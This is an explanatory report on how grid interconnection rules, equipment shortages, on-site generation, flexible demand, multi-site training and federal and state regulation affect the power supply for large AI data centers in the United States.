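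When a project withdraws, engineers may have to restudy the projects that remain. Suppose plant A needs a new line, and engineers study plant B on the assumption that A will pay for it. If A withdraws, they must study B again, and B may have to pay for the line. B might then withdraw too, which could force them to redo the study for plant C. In an extreme case reported by Works in Progress, a repeat study raised a 242 MW wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running.

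These problems come mainly from the rules for connecting to the grid. Projects affect one another because electricity flows along every available path, but the rules determine who may apply, how much applying costs, and whether engineers study projects one at a time or in groups. Many grid operators have begun to change those rules.

Shorter queues alone won't get plants built. PJM has cleared its old backlog and now aims to study new projects in one to two years. But 51 GW of its projects have signed agreements, and developers are building many of them slowly or not at all, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). The obstacles include state permits and equipment shortages.

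### How a grid with spare energy can refuse a customer

In the earlier example, existing customers used 900 MW at the yearly peak. Suppose they use 500 MW in a typical hour. Adding the data center would bring the total to 1,500 MW, which two lines could carry if the third failed. The grid could serve the site for most of the year, but the utility couldn't promise it 1 GW at all times.

The grid also needs enough power plants to meet peak demand. The United States uses a little under 500 GW on average, but its regional peaks add up to about 760 GW. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress. Grid batteries typically store only a few hours of output, so spare capacity on an April night can't meet demand on an August afternoon. A data center draws power steadily, so it adds to demand during the peak too.

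Planners generally compare the grid's spare capacity at the yearly peak with a new customer's full demand, without accounting for the customer's ability to use less power then. An analysis cited by Song and colleagues estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand, a tenth of the national peak, if customers accepted cuts of 0.25 percent. The difficulty therefore comes from a small number of hours, but a developer can't use this estimate to determine whether the lines to a particular site have room.

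Physics limits how much power a line can carry and requires supply to match demand at every moment. Promising full service in every hour is an institutional choice, and a reasonable one for hospitals and homes. In most hours, the country has enough electricity for its data centers and only needs to deliver it. Works in Progress goes too far in saying this without qualification, because in 2025 PJM could not buy enough generating capacity to cover its projected demand.

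### Transformers, turbines and workers

Long-distance lines carry electricity at high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers lower the voltage for customers. According to Wood Mackenzie, large transformers now take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest ones, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 (cited in Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*). *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites waits of up to four years for high-capacity models. Demand for power plant transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers rose 116 percent.

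The shortage could get worse. Demand for transformers and similar equipment could start to far exceed supply in 2027, with acute shortages by 2030, according to a Johns Hopkins University study cited in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption could leave the country 25 percent short of the transformers it needs, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). These forecasts depend on how many of their planned data centers developers actually build.

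Transformer manufacturers are expanding, but new factories take years to build. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy's planned $528 million plant in Mississippi won't start production until 2029. Its largest transformers will handle 160 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 160 MW, so a 1 GW site would need at least seven of them. More factories won't help much unless they can get the special steel used in transformer cores, and the mills that make it are already at capacity.

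Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious about adding capacity. A factory needs decades of orders to repay its cost, and US electricity demand barely grew for most of the past 25 years. Orders look strong today, but suppliers can't easily tell how many of the planned data centers will be built. Connection rules add to this uncertainty by encouraging speculative requests, although the shortage itself is one of manufacturing capacity.

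A substation can't operate safely without circuit breakers, so a late breaker can delay a site even after its transformers arrive. Late gas turbines also delay power plants. The major turbine makers already have orders extending past 2028, so buyers now order well before their plans are final. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their power to Microsoft. Ordering early protects companies that can afford it, but leaves fewer places in the queue for other buyers.

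Skilled labor is another industrial constraint. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so at first higher wages mostly move existing workers between projects. Utilities also need engineers to carry out connection studies. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says the industry got out of practice at building during the years of flat demand. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now*, reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules developers want.

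### How AI training can disturb a grid

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. An H100 chip's power use can fall 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings. If 50,000 H100s paused together, their power use would fall by about 28 MW. At a 1 GW site where chips used 40 percent of the power and all worked on one training run, the drop could reach 320 MW unless other equipment offset some of it.

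Power plants can't follow such rapid changes. Denmark's grid operator lets large customers change their demand by up to 60 MW a minute, and Alberta's allows only 10. The chips can change demand by 320 MW in milliseconds, but the same change would take more than five minutes under the Danish limit and 32 minutes under Alberta's.

Repeated swings in power demand can do more harm than a single one. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes training loads that rise and fall by tens of megawatts every 1 to 20 seconds. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another, and a load that changes at the same rate can amplify these oscillations, as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. Faster oscillations can damage generator shafts. Running a trained model for users causes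 smaller swings in demand than training does, because the work is spread over smaller groups of servers that don't all pause together.

Grid operators have already seen power oscillations at large electronic loads. At one site in Texas, the oscillations were 15 to 20 MW at lower power and grew to about 50 MW as the site drew more. AI training isn't always the cause. Thomas and Matevosyan link a similar event in Dominion Energy's territory to a data center's backup power system and changing grid conditions.

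Engineers can reduce these swings at the site. The *EasyRider* prototype stores enough energy in each server rack to spread an 80 percent drop in power over tens of seconds. The *EasyRider* paper also reports that some data center projects have been refused because of the instability training can cause, so this equipment could help a developer get connected as well as protect the grid.

Thomas and Matevosyan wrote in June 2026 that a 1 GW data center did not have to meet the reliability standards NERC sets for the North American grid, although a 20 MW wind farm did. NERC was drafting standards for large loads at the time. In May it had issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), requiring action from the grid companies under its authority, which did not include data centers.

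## Ways around a slow grid connection

A developer who can't wait years for a grid connection can build generators at the site, connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained, or divide a training run among several sites that each have some power available.

### Generating power on site

The industry calls power that a site makes for itself "behind-the-meter", because it never passes through the utility's meter. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for such power at AI data centers. About 20 GW of that came in the second quarter of 2026. Far less is running, and they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026.

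Most of this equipment runs on natural gas. Some turbines are adapted jet engines that produce 30 to 115 MW each, while the largest models produce about 400 MW and use less fuel per unit of electricity. Piston engines produce 0.5 to 20 MW each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes how some developers have improvised, with plans to park truck-mounted turbines outside data centers and to reuse engines from Boeing 747s.

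The biggest turbine makers have sold out past 2030, so many developers now order piston engines, which utilities rarely want. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can generate over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity powers the cooling and covers for engines that break down or need maintenance.

A power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, and it must do several jobs that a grid normally does, such as absorbing sudden changes in demand. On a large grid, the momentum of many spinning generators absorbs these changes. At xAI's Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings.

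Ordinary breakers may also fail to cut off a short circuit when the power comes from batteries, solar panels or fuel cells. A breaker trips when the current rises far above normal. Engines and turbines send five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, which is enough to trip it, but the other sources deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs.

Gas can also arrive late. The pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, was due in August 2026, but regulators had not approved a route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, so the shortages that delay grid connections affect them too.

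Forecasts of how much on-site power developers will build differ widely. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) project more than 40 GW at US data centers by 2028 and expect on-site plants to power well over half of new sites from then on. They argue that the country adds only about 15 GW of dependable generating capacity a year, which data centers must share with everyone else.

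On a Latitude Media podcast, Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus rejected that timeline. He said an off-grid site takes 36 to 48 months to build at best, that too few people know how to do the electrical work, and that developers might build 10 GW over five years. His co-host Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor, said major investors won't finance such sites.

Both sides have a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 40 GW forecast, sells data on this equipment, and Voltus sells services that help customers reduce demand at peak times. Shah's claim about financing looks too strong, because OpenAI has signed contracts with Oracle worth over $150 billion for two sites that depend on on-site power. But capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 3.7 each year to go from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to 40 GW at the end of 2028. If it doubled each year, it would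 reach 12 GW.

Many developers see on-site power as a temporary source until the grid connection arrives. They can then keep the generators as backup or move them to another site.

### What a year's delay costs

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, so the choice depends on how much an earlier start is worth. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* for a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs about 131 MW. At each of 4,317 locations across the continental United States, they compared grid power, gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. On-site plants had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99 percent of hours.

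The two solar designs differ in the type of current they use. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), while the grid carries alternating current (AC). Keeping the whole site on DC avoids converting the power back and forth, and it lowered the cost of solar power by an average of 18 percent.

Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computation that a developer loses while waiting for power:

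value of lost computation = number of chips × idle hours × rental price per chip-hour

speed-adjusted cost = (capital costs + operating costs + value of lost computation) ÷ electricity delivered

The calculation discounts each term by 7 percent a year. It uses a rental price of $2.40 an hour, the going rate for an H100 in May 2025, because an owner with no better use for a chip could rent it out.

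| Power source | Time until power | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, DC | 2 years | 85% | 55% |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

The grid is generally the cheapest of these options if the value of lost computation is ignored. A year's delay changes the ranking because the lost computation is worth $2.1 billion (100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40).

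The extra cost of on-site power is much smaller in any one year. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC solar with batteries costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial customers in East Texas pay less than 6 cents for grid power. The site would draw about 100 MW on average, or 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so paying 21 cents more per kilowatt-hour would add $184 million a year.

But the developer pays that extra cost every year. Over 25 years, discounted at 7 percent, it comes to about $2.1 billion, the same as the cost of a one-year delay. At these prices, solar has to start about a year before the grid connection to break even. Newkirk and colleagues find that the grid is the better option in East Texas and Georgia, where they assume a three-year wait. Where the wait is five years, solar avoids three years of lost computation for the same extra cost.

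The cost of solar power also depends heavily on the weather, above all on the worst run of cloudy days, because the batteries must power the site through it. A site in Colorado and a foggy site in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

### Testing the assumptions

Good data on how long customers wait for a grid connection are scarce, so Newkirk and colleagues used the waits of power plants. This probably understates the wait in busy markets. They assume three years in Georgia and at most five anywhere, while Song and colleagues report five years in Atlanta and seven in Virginia. Newkirk and colleagues also leave out the cost of any grid upgrades the site would need. Correcting either problem would strengthen the case for on-site power.

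The value of a chip-hour is less certain. The calculation applies the May 2025 rental price to every idle hour, even several years ahead, although older chips lose value as better ones arrive. At the median location, solar and the grid cost the same if a chip-hour is worth $1.61, so if the rental price fell by a third, solar would lose its cost advantage in about half the country.

A developer who knows that a site will open late can also buy the chips later, so it loses the rental income but postpones the cost of the chips. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 68 cents an hour, which leaves a net loss of $1.72 an hour. Postponing the cost of servers, networking and buildings would reduce the loss further, quite possibly below $1.61. The full $2.40 is a better measure of the loss for a company that already has chips in a warehouse.

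For the leading AI companies, even $2.40 may be too low. That is about $20 billion a year per gigawatt of computing equipment, while Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt serving paying customers can bring in $100 billion a year. The $100 billion is a best case, because AI companies use much of their compute for research. But even at a fraction of that value, these companies would gain more from an early start than Newkirk and colleagues assume.

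The 85 percent figure depends most on the assumption about gas. Newkirk and colleagues considered only turbines, not piston engines or fuel cells, and assumed a three-year wait for delivery. Yet Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. If gas and solar both took two years, delay would cost the same for each, and the better choice would be the cheaper source of energy. For a site this large, that is gas in most locations. The 85 percent figure therefore reflects the turbine backlog at least as much as the merits of solar power.

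xAI's speed isn't a safe guide for everyone, since it relied on temporary turbines whose pollution drew strong local opposition. The two-year schedule for solar is also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and they acknowledge that some protective equipment for DC systems isn't yet on the market. Their percentages also count places on a map, not places where companies want to build. A developer who needs to be near Washington or Chicago gains nothing from cheap solar power in Arizona.

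Some companies want to put solar-powered data centers in orbit, where sunlight can be almost continuous and there is no grid to wait for. The cost depends heavily on launch prices. In a 2025 study for its Suncatcher project, Google used an existing communications satellite as a guide. It weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of power, so launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the lowest price at the time. At $200 a kilogram, which Google thought possible by the mid-2030s, it would cost $4 billion, close to the price of an on-site gas plant. But the satellites would cost extra and might last only about five years. They would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water in space to carry heat away. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to relieve a power shortage before 2030.

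### Using less power at peak times

A data center that can cut its power use in the few hours when the grid is full may not need to wait for new lines and power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates that US grids could take on 76 GW of such flexible load.

The study used nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas that together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand. For each area, it took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the limit, since planners had prepared to serve that much. It then added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the limit.

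Suppose an area's record demand is 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW. In an hour when other customers use 98 GW, the new load must fall by 3 GW. When they use 95 GW or less, it can run at full power.

| Share of yearly use the new load gives up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
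| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A quarter of a percent of a year's electricity equals 22 hours of use at full power. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, and in 88 percent of those hours the new load keeps at least half its power.

At $2.40 per chip-hour, losing 22 hours a year would cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $5 million, while a year's delay would cost 400 times as much. A site could avoid the smaller loss by running on batteries or generators during the cuts.

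Norris and colleagues warn that their totals don't accurately estimate how much load could connect, mainly because they didn't model transmission lines. Their limit may also be too low, because planners keep reserves above past peaks, or too high in areas that have closed power plants since setting their records. The headroom can be used only once, and going from 76 to 126 GW of new load would require cuts four times as deep.

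A later study did include transmission lines. Princeton University and two energy software companies, encoord and Camus, simulated six possible sites for 500 MW data centers on one utility's real network. Astrid Atkinson of Camus and Jesse Jenkins of Princeton described the results to Roberts (2026), in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*. Two sites would have needed almost no cuts to avoid overloading the lines. The other four would have needed cuts totaling 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours a year. At three of those four, the longest cut lasted five hours, short enough for batteries to cover. At the fourth, it lasted 16 hours.

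These results fit the Duke estimate, though they come from one utility. Jenkins also said that some places on a grid might need cuts in demand half the time, and that developers should not build there. Camus sells software for managing flexible demand, so it benefits if utilities adopt the idea.

There have been few real-world tests with AI. In 2025 the company Emerald AI ran a trial on 256 chips at a commercial data center in Phoenix. By slowing or pausing less urgent jobs, its software reduced the chips' power use by 25 percent for three hours while the remaining work met its performance targets. That is about the average cut over the 85 hours in the Duke estimate, but some of those hours require much deeper cuts. The trial's 256 chips are also a tiny fraction of a large training cluster.

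Bitcoin miners in Texas have shown that large computing sites can cut their power demand further. Norris and colleagues cite a company that at times reduced its demand by 95 percent and in one month earned more from doing so than from mining. But mining is easier to interrupt than AI. A miner can stop at any moment and lose little, whereas a training run has to save its progress first, and users notice when a chatbot slows down.

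Google can move some work to other data centers instead of stopping it. Atkinson, who used to work on reliability at Google, told Roberts that she could move all the work out of a data center within a couple of seconds. Google built this ability to keep services running when equipment fails, and it works best for services that already run in several places.

Flexibility isn't yet common despite its low cost, partly because of contracts. Microsoft and Amazon rent many of their servers to customers and have often promised those customers access to particular machines at all times, so they can't switch those machines off to help the grid. Atkinson considers these contracts a bigger obstacle than the technology.

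Reliability may matter less than it once did. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim to run only 99 percent of the time. That target allows 88 hours of downtime a year, four times the loss in the Duke estimate.

Another reason is that few utilities have offered anything in return. A data center that agrees to cuts but still has to wait for every grid upgrade gains nothing. Developers also need a limit on how often the utility can cut their power. Atkinson proposes dividing a site's power into a guaranteed part and a flexible part. The contract might allow the utility to cut the flexible part up to 20 percent of the time. In the simulation the utility needed cuts less than 1 percent of the time, but a lender might plan for the full 20 percent.

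Texas has begun to offer such terms. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a flexible customer can connect at its full requested size if the grid operator can reduce its power in real time. Until new lines are ready, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW when existing lines are overloaded. Under another option, a 1,000 MW data center with its own generators could connect by agreeing never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center behind the 76 GW estimate, recommends that states define flexible large loads as a separate class of customer.

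Hade expects flexibility to account for about 90 percent of new data center connections over the next three to five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues doubt that it will spread quickly. Contracts and grid rules can in principle change faster than factories can build turbines, which favors Hade's view. But his forecast depends on dozens of utilities changing their procedures at about the same time, and utilities have little experience relying on customers to cut hundreds of megawatts on request.

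### Training one model at several sites

The largest training run of 2030 may need more power than any one site can get. Companies could link several data centers with fiber-optic cable and split the run among them. A 10 GW run split evenly among a dozen sites would need about 830 MW at each, less than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic already draws.

The sites have to share what they learn. In the usual method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. From time to time the sites send their changes to a central computer, which averages them and sends back an updated model. Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, give the time for each transfer:

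transfer time = 2 × distance ÷ signal speed + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

When distant sites train a model together, limited bandwidth delays updates much more than distance does. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds, whereas a signal takes about a hundredth of a second to make the round trip through fiber between sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

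If the sites exchanged updates after every 10 seconds of work and stopped to wait each time, their chips would be idle more than 60 percent of the time. Working for 10 minutes between exchanges would cut the idle time to under 3 percent. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may need more training to reach the same quality. Developers can also compress the updates or send them while the chips keep working.

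Another approach is to place different parts of the model at different sites. The parts must constantly exchange intermediate results, which requires very fast dedicated links. Mehboob and Zink report that Microsoft uses this approach to connect data centers in different states, and that Google spreads the training of its largest models across several campuses and metropolitan areas. Companies that own their networks can therefore already train across sites, but it is less certain how well this works over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers.

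PowerScale is a system for reducing the energy that sites waste while they communicate and wait. It groups sites that are close together and have similar amounts of power. The sites in a group exchange updates often and wait for one another. Each group sends a combined update to the central computer without waiting for the other groups. It sends these updates less often as training progresses and the changes get smaller.

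Mehboob and Zink simulated 100 sites training a small image-recognition model. PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than a system in which every site reported directly to the center in each round, and about 2.4 times less than PowerTrip, the best previous method they tested. It took about as long as PowerTrip to reach the same accuracy. On a text-prediction task, PowerScale used only 1.65 times less energy than the direct-reporting system and 1.15 times less than PowerTrip.

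These savings are weak evidence about frontier training. The image model has only about 11 million parameters, so a real update would be roughly 45 megabytes. The simulation instead used 1.5 gigabytes to imitate the balance between computing and communication in a larger system, so the share of energy lost to communication was partly an assumption. The savings are also measured against other ways of training across many sites. PowerScale doesn't reduce the energy used for the training computation itself, so the results give no reason to expect a dozen sites to use less electricity than one.

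In simulations where each site had between 10 and 100 percent of its full power, regrouping the sites during training reduced energy use by 38 percent and training time by 22.5 percent compared with fixed groups. This result is more useful to a developer short of power, because a company that trained this way could let one site slow down when its local grid was strained while the others carried on. That would make it easier to accept a flexible connection.

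Spreading a training run over several sites helps when no single location can supply enough power, but not when a whole region is short of generating capacity, because total demand is at least as high as before. The developer also has to obtain a dozen grid connections of 830 MW each, and each would still count as a very large load.

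## How permits, grid rules and local opposition speed or slow construction

A company that spreads a training run over a dozen sites needs separate approvals for each one. No single authority in the United States can grant all the approvals for a site, and in 2026 the authorities argued over which of them should set the rules for data centers.

### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides control of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate sales to final customers and usually decide where power plants and lines may go. Regional grid operators such as PJM plan the grid under a rulebook, called a tariff, that FERC must approve.

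| Decision about a 1 GW data center | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the land may hold a data center | County or city |
| What the site pays for electricity | State utility commission |
| Where a new power line may run | Each state it crosses, plus federal agencies on federal land |
| How much the site's own generators may pollute | State or local air agency, under federal law |
| Which grid upgrades the site needs | Local utility and regional grid operator |
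| The terms of transmission service | FERC |

A data center is a final customer for electricity, so states claim authority over it. But a 1 GW site can overload lines in neighboring states, which gives FERC a claim too. This dispute largely doesn't affect two busy markets, Texas and Georgia. Most of Texas has its own grid, over which FERC has little authority, and Georgia's main utilities don't belong to a regional grid operator.

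### The dispute over large loads

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to write rules for connecting large loads in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" way, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC presses grid operators on data center large load interconnections* (2026). The department wanted standard procedures across the country, so that a developer with a 1 GW site would follow the same steps in Ohio as in California. It also wanted engineers to study data centers together with power plants, because a data center next to a new plant may need fewer new lines than either would need alone.

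PJM (2025) warned that a central process would add costs and delays, as the process for power plants had done. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and decided an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient.

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or fix them within 60 days. FERC listed what the rules should cover, including study procedures, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and new services for flexible loads. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought this approach would temporarily shield FERC from lawsuits over its authority. The order did less than the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). But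 Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust because it lacked provisions for such customers. The order suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site.

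The developer of a 1 GW site would have a published application process and could choose a flexible connection. The developer would also have to sign a standard contract with a minimum payment toward the utility's transmission costs, which White & Case describes as backed by strict financial safeguards. If the developer canceled after the utility had built a $500 million line, other customers would be less likely to have to pay the full cost. Little would change for sites with existing agreements, because FERC told the operators to minimize disruption to them.

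Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not settle how customers share the cost of network upgrades. A contract can guarantee that a data center pays its assigned share, but that share may still be too small.

### FERC's rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

Better connection rules don't help much if a region lacks power plants, and PJM can't turn customers away for that reason. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint seeking authority for PJM to reject large loads it could not serve reliably, but FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, as RTO Insider's *FERC denies IMM complaint* reports.

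In August PJM proposed connecting new large loads that did not bring enough generation of their own, but cutting their power first in a shortage (*Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal*, 2026). PJM's *CIFP framework for service during periods of insufficient resource adequacy* (2026) set the cutoff date at June 1, 2027, so a site already running by then would keep ordinary service.

Suppose a 1 GW data center opened in 2028 and brought 400 MW of new dependable supply. In an emergency, the utility might have had to cut power to the remaining 600 MW of demand before cutting power to households. From the 2029/2030 capacity auction onward, PJM would also have stopped buying reserves for that 600 MW, so the site's demand would not have raised the auction price for everyone else.

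FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

The rejection spared the 1 GW site a region-wide duty to accept power cuts first, but the benefit is mixed. The Duke study suggests that a few hours of cuts a year would cost a developer far less than a long wait for power, and without a regional rule each state may write its own. The supply shortage also remains, which gives states and counties a reason to refuse new sites.

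PJM's second remedy was an emergency auction to pay for new power supplies. It was due to open on September 30, but PJM postponed it after FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated that the auction might need to buy only 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A target that can fall by more than 90 percent within months is a poor basis for deciding how many power plants to build. The Energy Department has urged PJM to track which projects are delayed or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new plants pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

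### PJM's single one-year review

PJM asked FERC to pause the June case while it prepared a proposal, which it filed on November 16. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that four other grid operators also filed plans. These plans put more weight on flexible service, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own supply.

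PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) explains that applicants would have to show funding and readiness earlier, which should weed out speculative projects.

At the chip rental price that Newkirk and colleagues used, a 1 GW site loses about $16 billion of computation for each year it waits. But shortening the study by a year saves a full year only if everything else can also happen a year sooner. Suppose the study is cut from two years to one, and a transformer takes two and a half years to arrive. If the utility orders the transformer after the study, the total wait falls from four and a half years to three and a half. If the developer has already ordered it, it arrives on the same day either way, and the shorter study may save little.

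Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the joint study plan would delay both power plants and customers. That could happen if one large withdrawal forced engineers to repeat the study for everyone in the group. But a joint study could save time by matching a data center with a nearby plant. The result will probably depend on whether the new financial requirements prevent late withdrawals. PJM has no experience with a joint study of this size.

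Grouping projects also means that a missed deadline can cause a long delay. The reactor developer Oklo said a 750 MW project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current study cycle, but FERC declined to reinstate the project (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

PJM has a separate fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years. It accepts up to ten requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would provide 5 GW toward 32 GW of new demand.

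Earlier reforms give some reason for caution. In June 2026, the trade group Advanced Energy United found that grid operators had made significant progress in changing their rules for connecting power plants, but it saw no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*).

### Environmental review

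The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a decision's environmental effects before making it. The law applies when a project needs federal permits, land or money. A data center on private land often avoids it, but long power lines and pipelines usually can't, because they cross wetlands, rivers and federal property.

The agency first decides how much study a project needs. Routine actions qualify for a categorical exclusion, which involves little paperwork. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. A project with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement. The agency asks the public what to examine, publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version. It then makes its decision, which opponents can challenge in court.

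The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. It also estimated that fewer than 1 percent of reviews require one. Environmental review therefore severely delays a small number of projects, including some of the long transmission lines that a region needs most.

In 2023, Congress set deadlines of two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover. That year, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures meant to finish some impact statements in 28 days. The procedures covered fossil fuels, nuclear power and several other sources, but excluded wind and solar.

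The main permitting bill, the SPEED Act, passed the House of Representatives in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196. It would cut the time allowed for filing lawsuits from six years to 150 days and make it harder for courts to cancel an approval. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but leading Democrats there broke off talks days after the House vote because the administration had halted offshore wind projects that already had permits.

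Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as Arshad reports, so they will control the next attempt. A new bill will probably give more weight to power lines and to protecting permits for wind and solar.

Even a strong federal law would leave many data centers waiting, because it would not change county zoning votes or increase the supply of gas turbines. A developer that builds a gas plant on private land still needs an air permit, and the Clean Air Act allows regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major permit.

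### Siting a power line

States usually decide where transmission lines go. A line that crosses three states needs approval from all three, and a state in the middle may get towers on its land but little benefit for its residents. Large lines often take about ten years from proposal to operation, and some take much longer. Developers proposed SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

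FERC approves the routes of interstate gas pipelines, and its approval lets the pipeline company take land from unwilling owners if it pays them. For power lines, FERC can overrule states only inside corridors that the Energy Department has designated. This legal difference helps explain why many developers would rather bring gas to a data center than wait for a long power line.

Stronger federal authority would not remove local conflict. In 2023, PJM approved the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a power line of about 67 miles, partly to serve growing demand from data centers. Many landowners refused to let surveyors onto their property, so the developer had to go to court for access.

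### Policies that restrict supply

The Trump administration asked FERC to connect data centers faster, but it has also slowed some of the power plants that could supply them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a stop to new federal approvals for wind projects, and a federal judge struck down the order that December. The Interior Department also began requiring its top officials to review wind and solar decisions that lower-level staff had previously handled.

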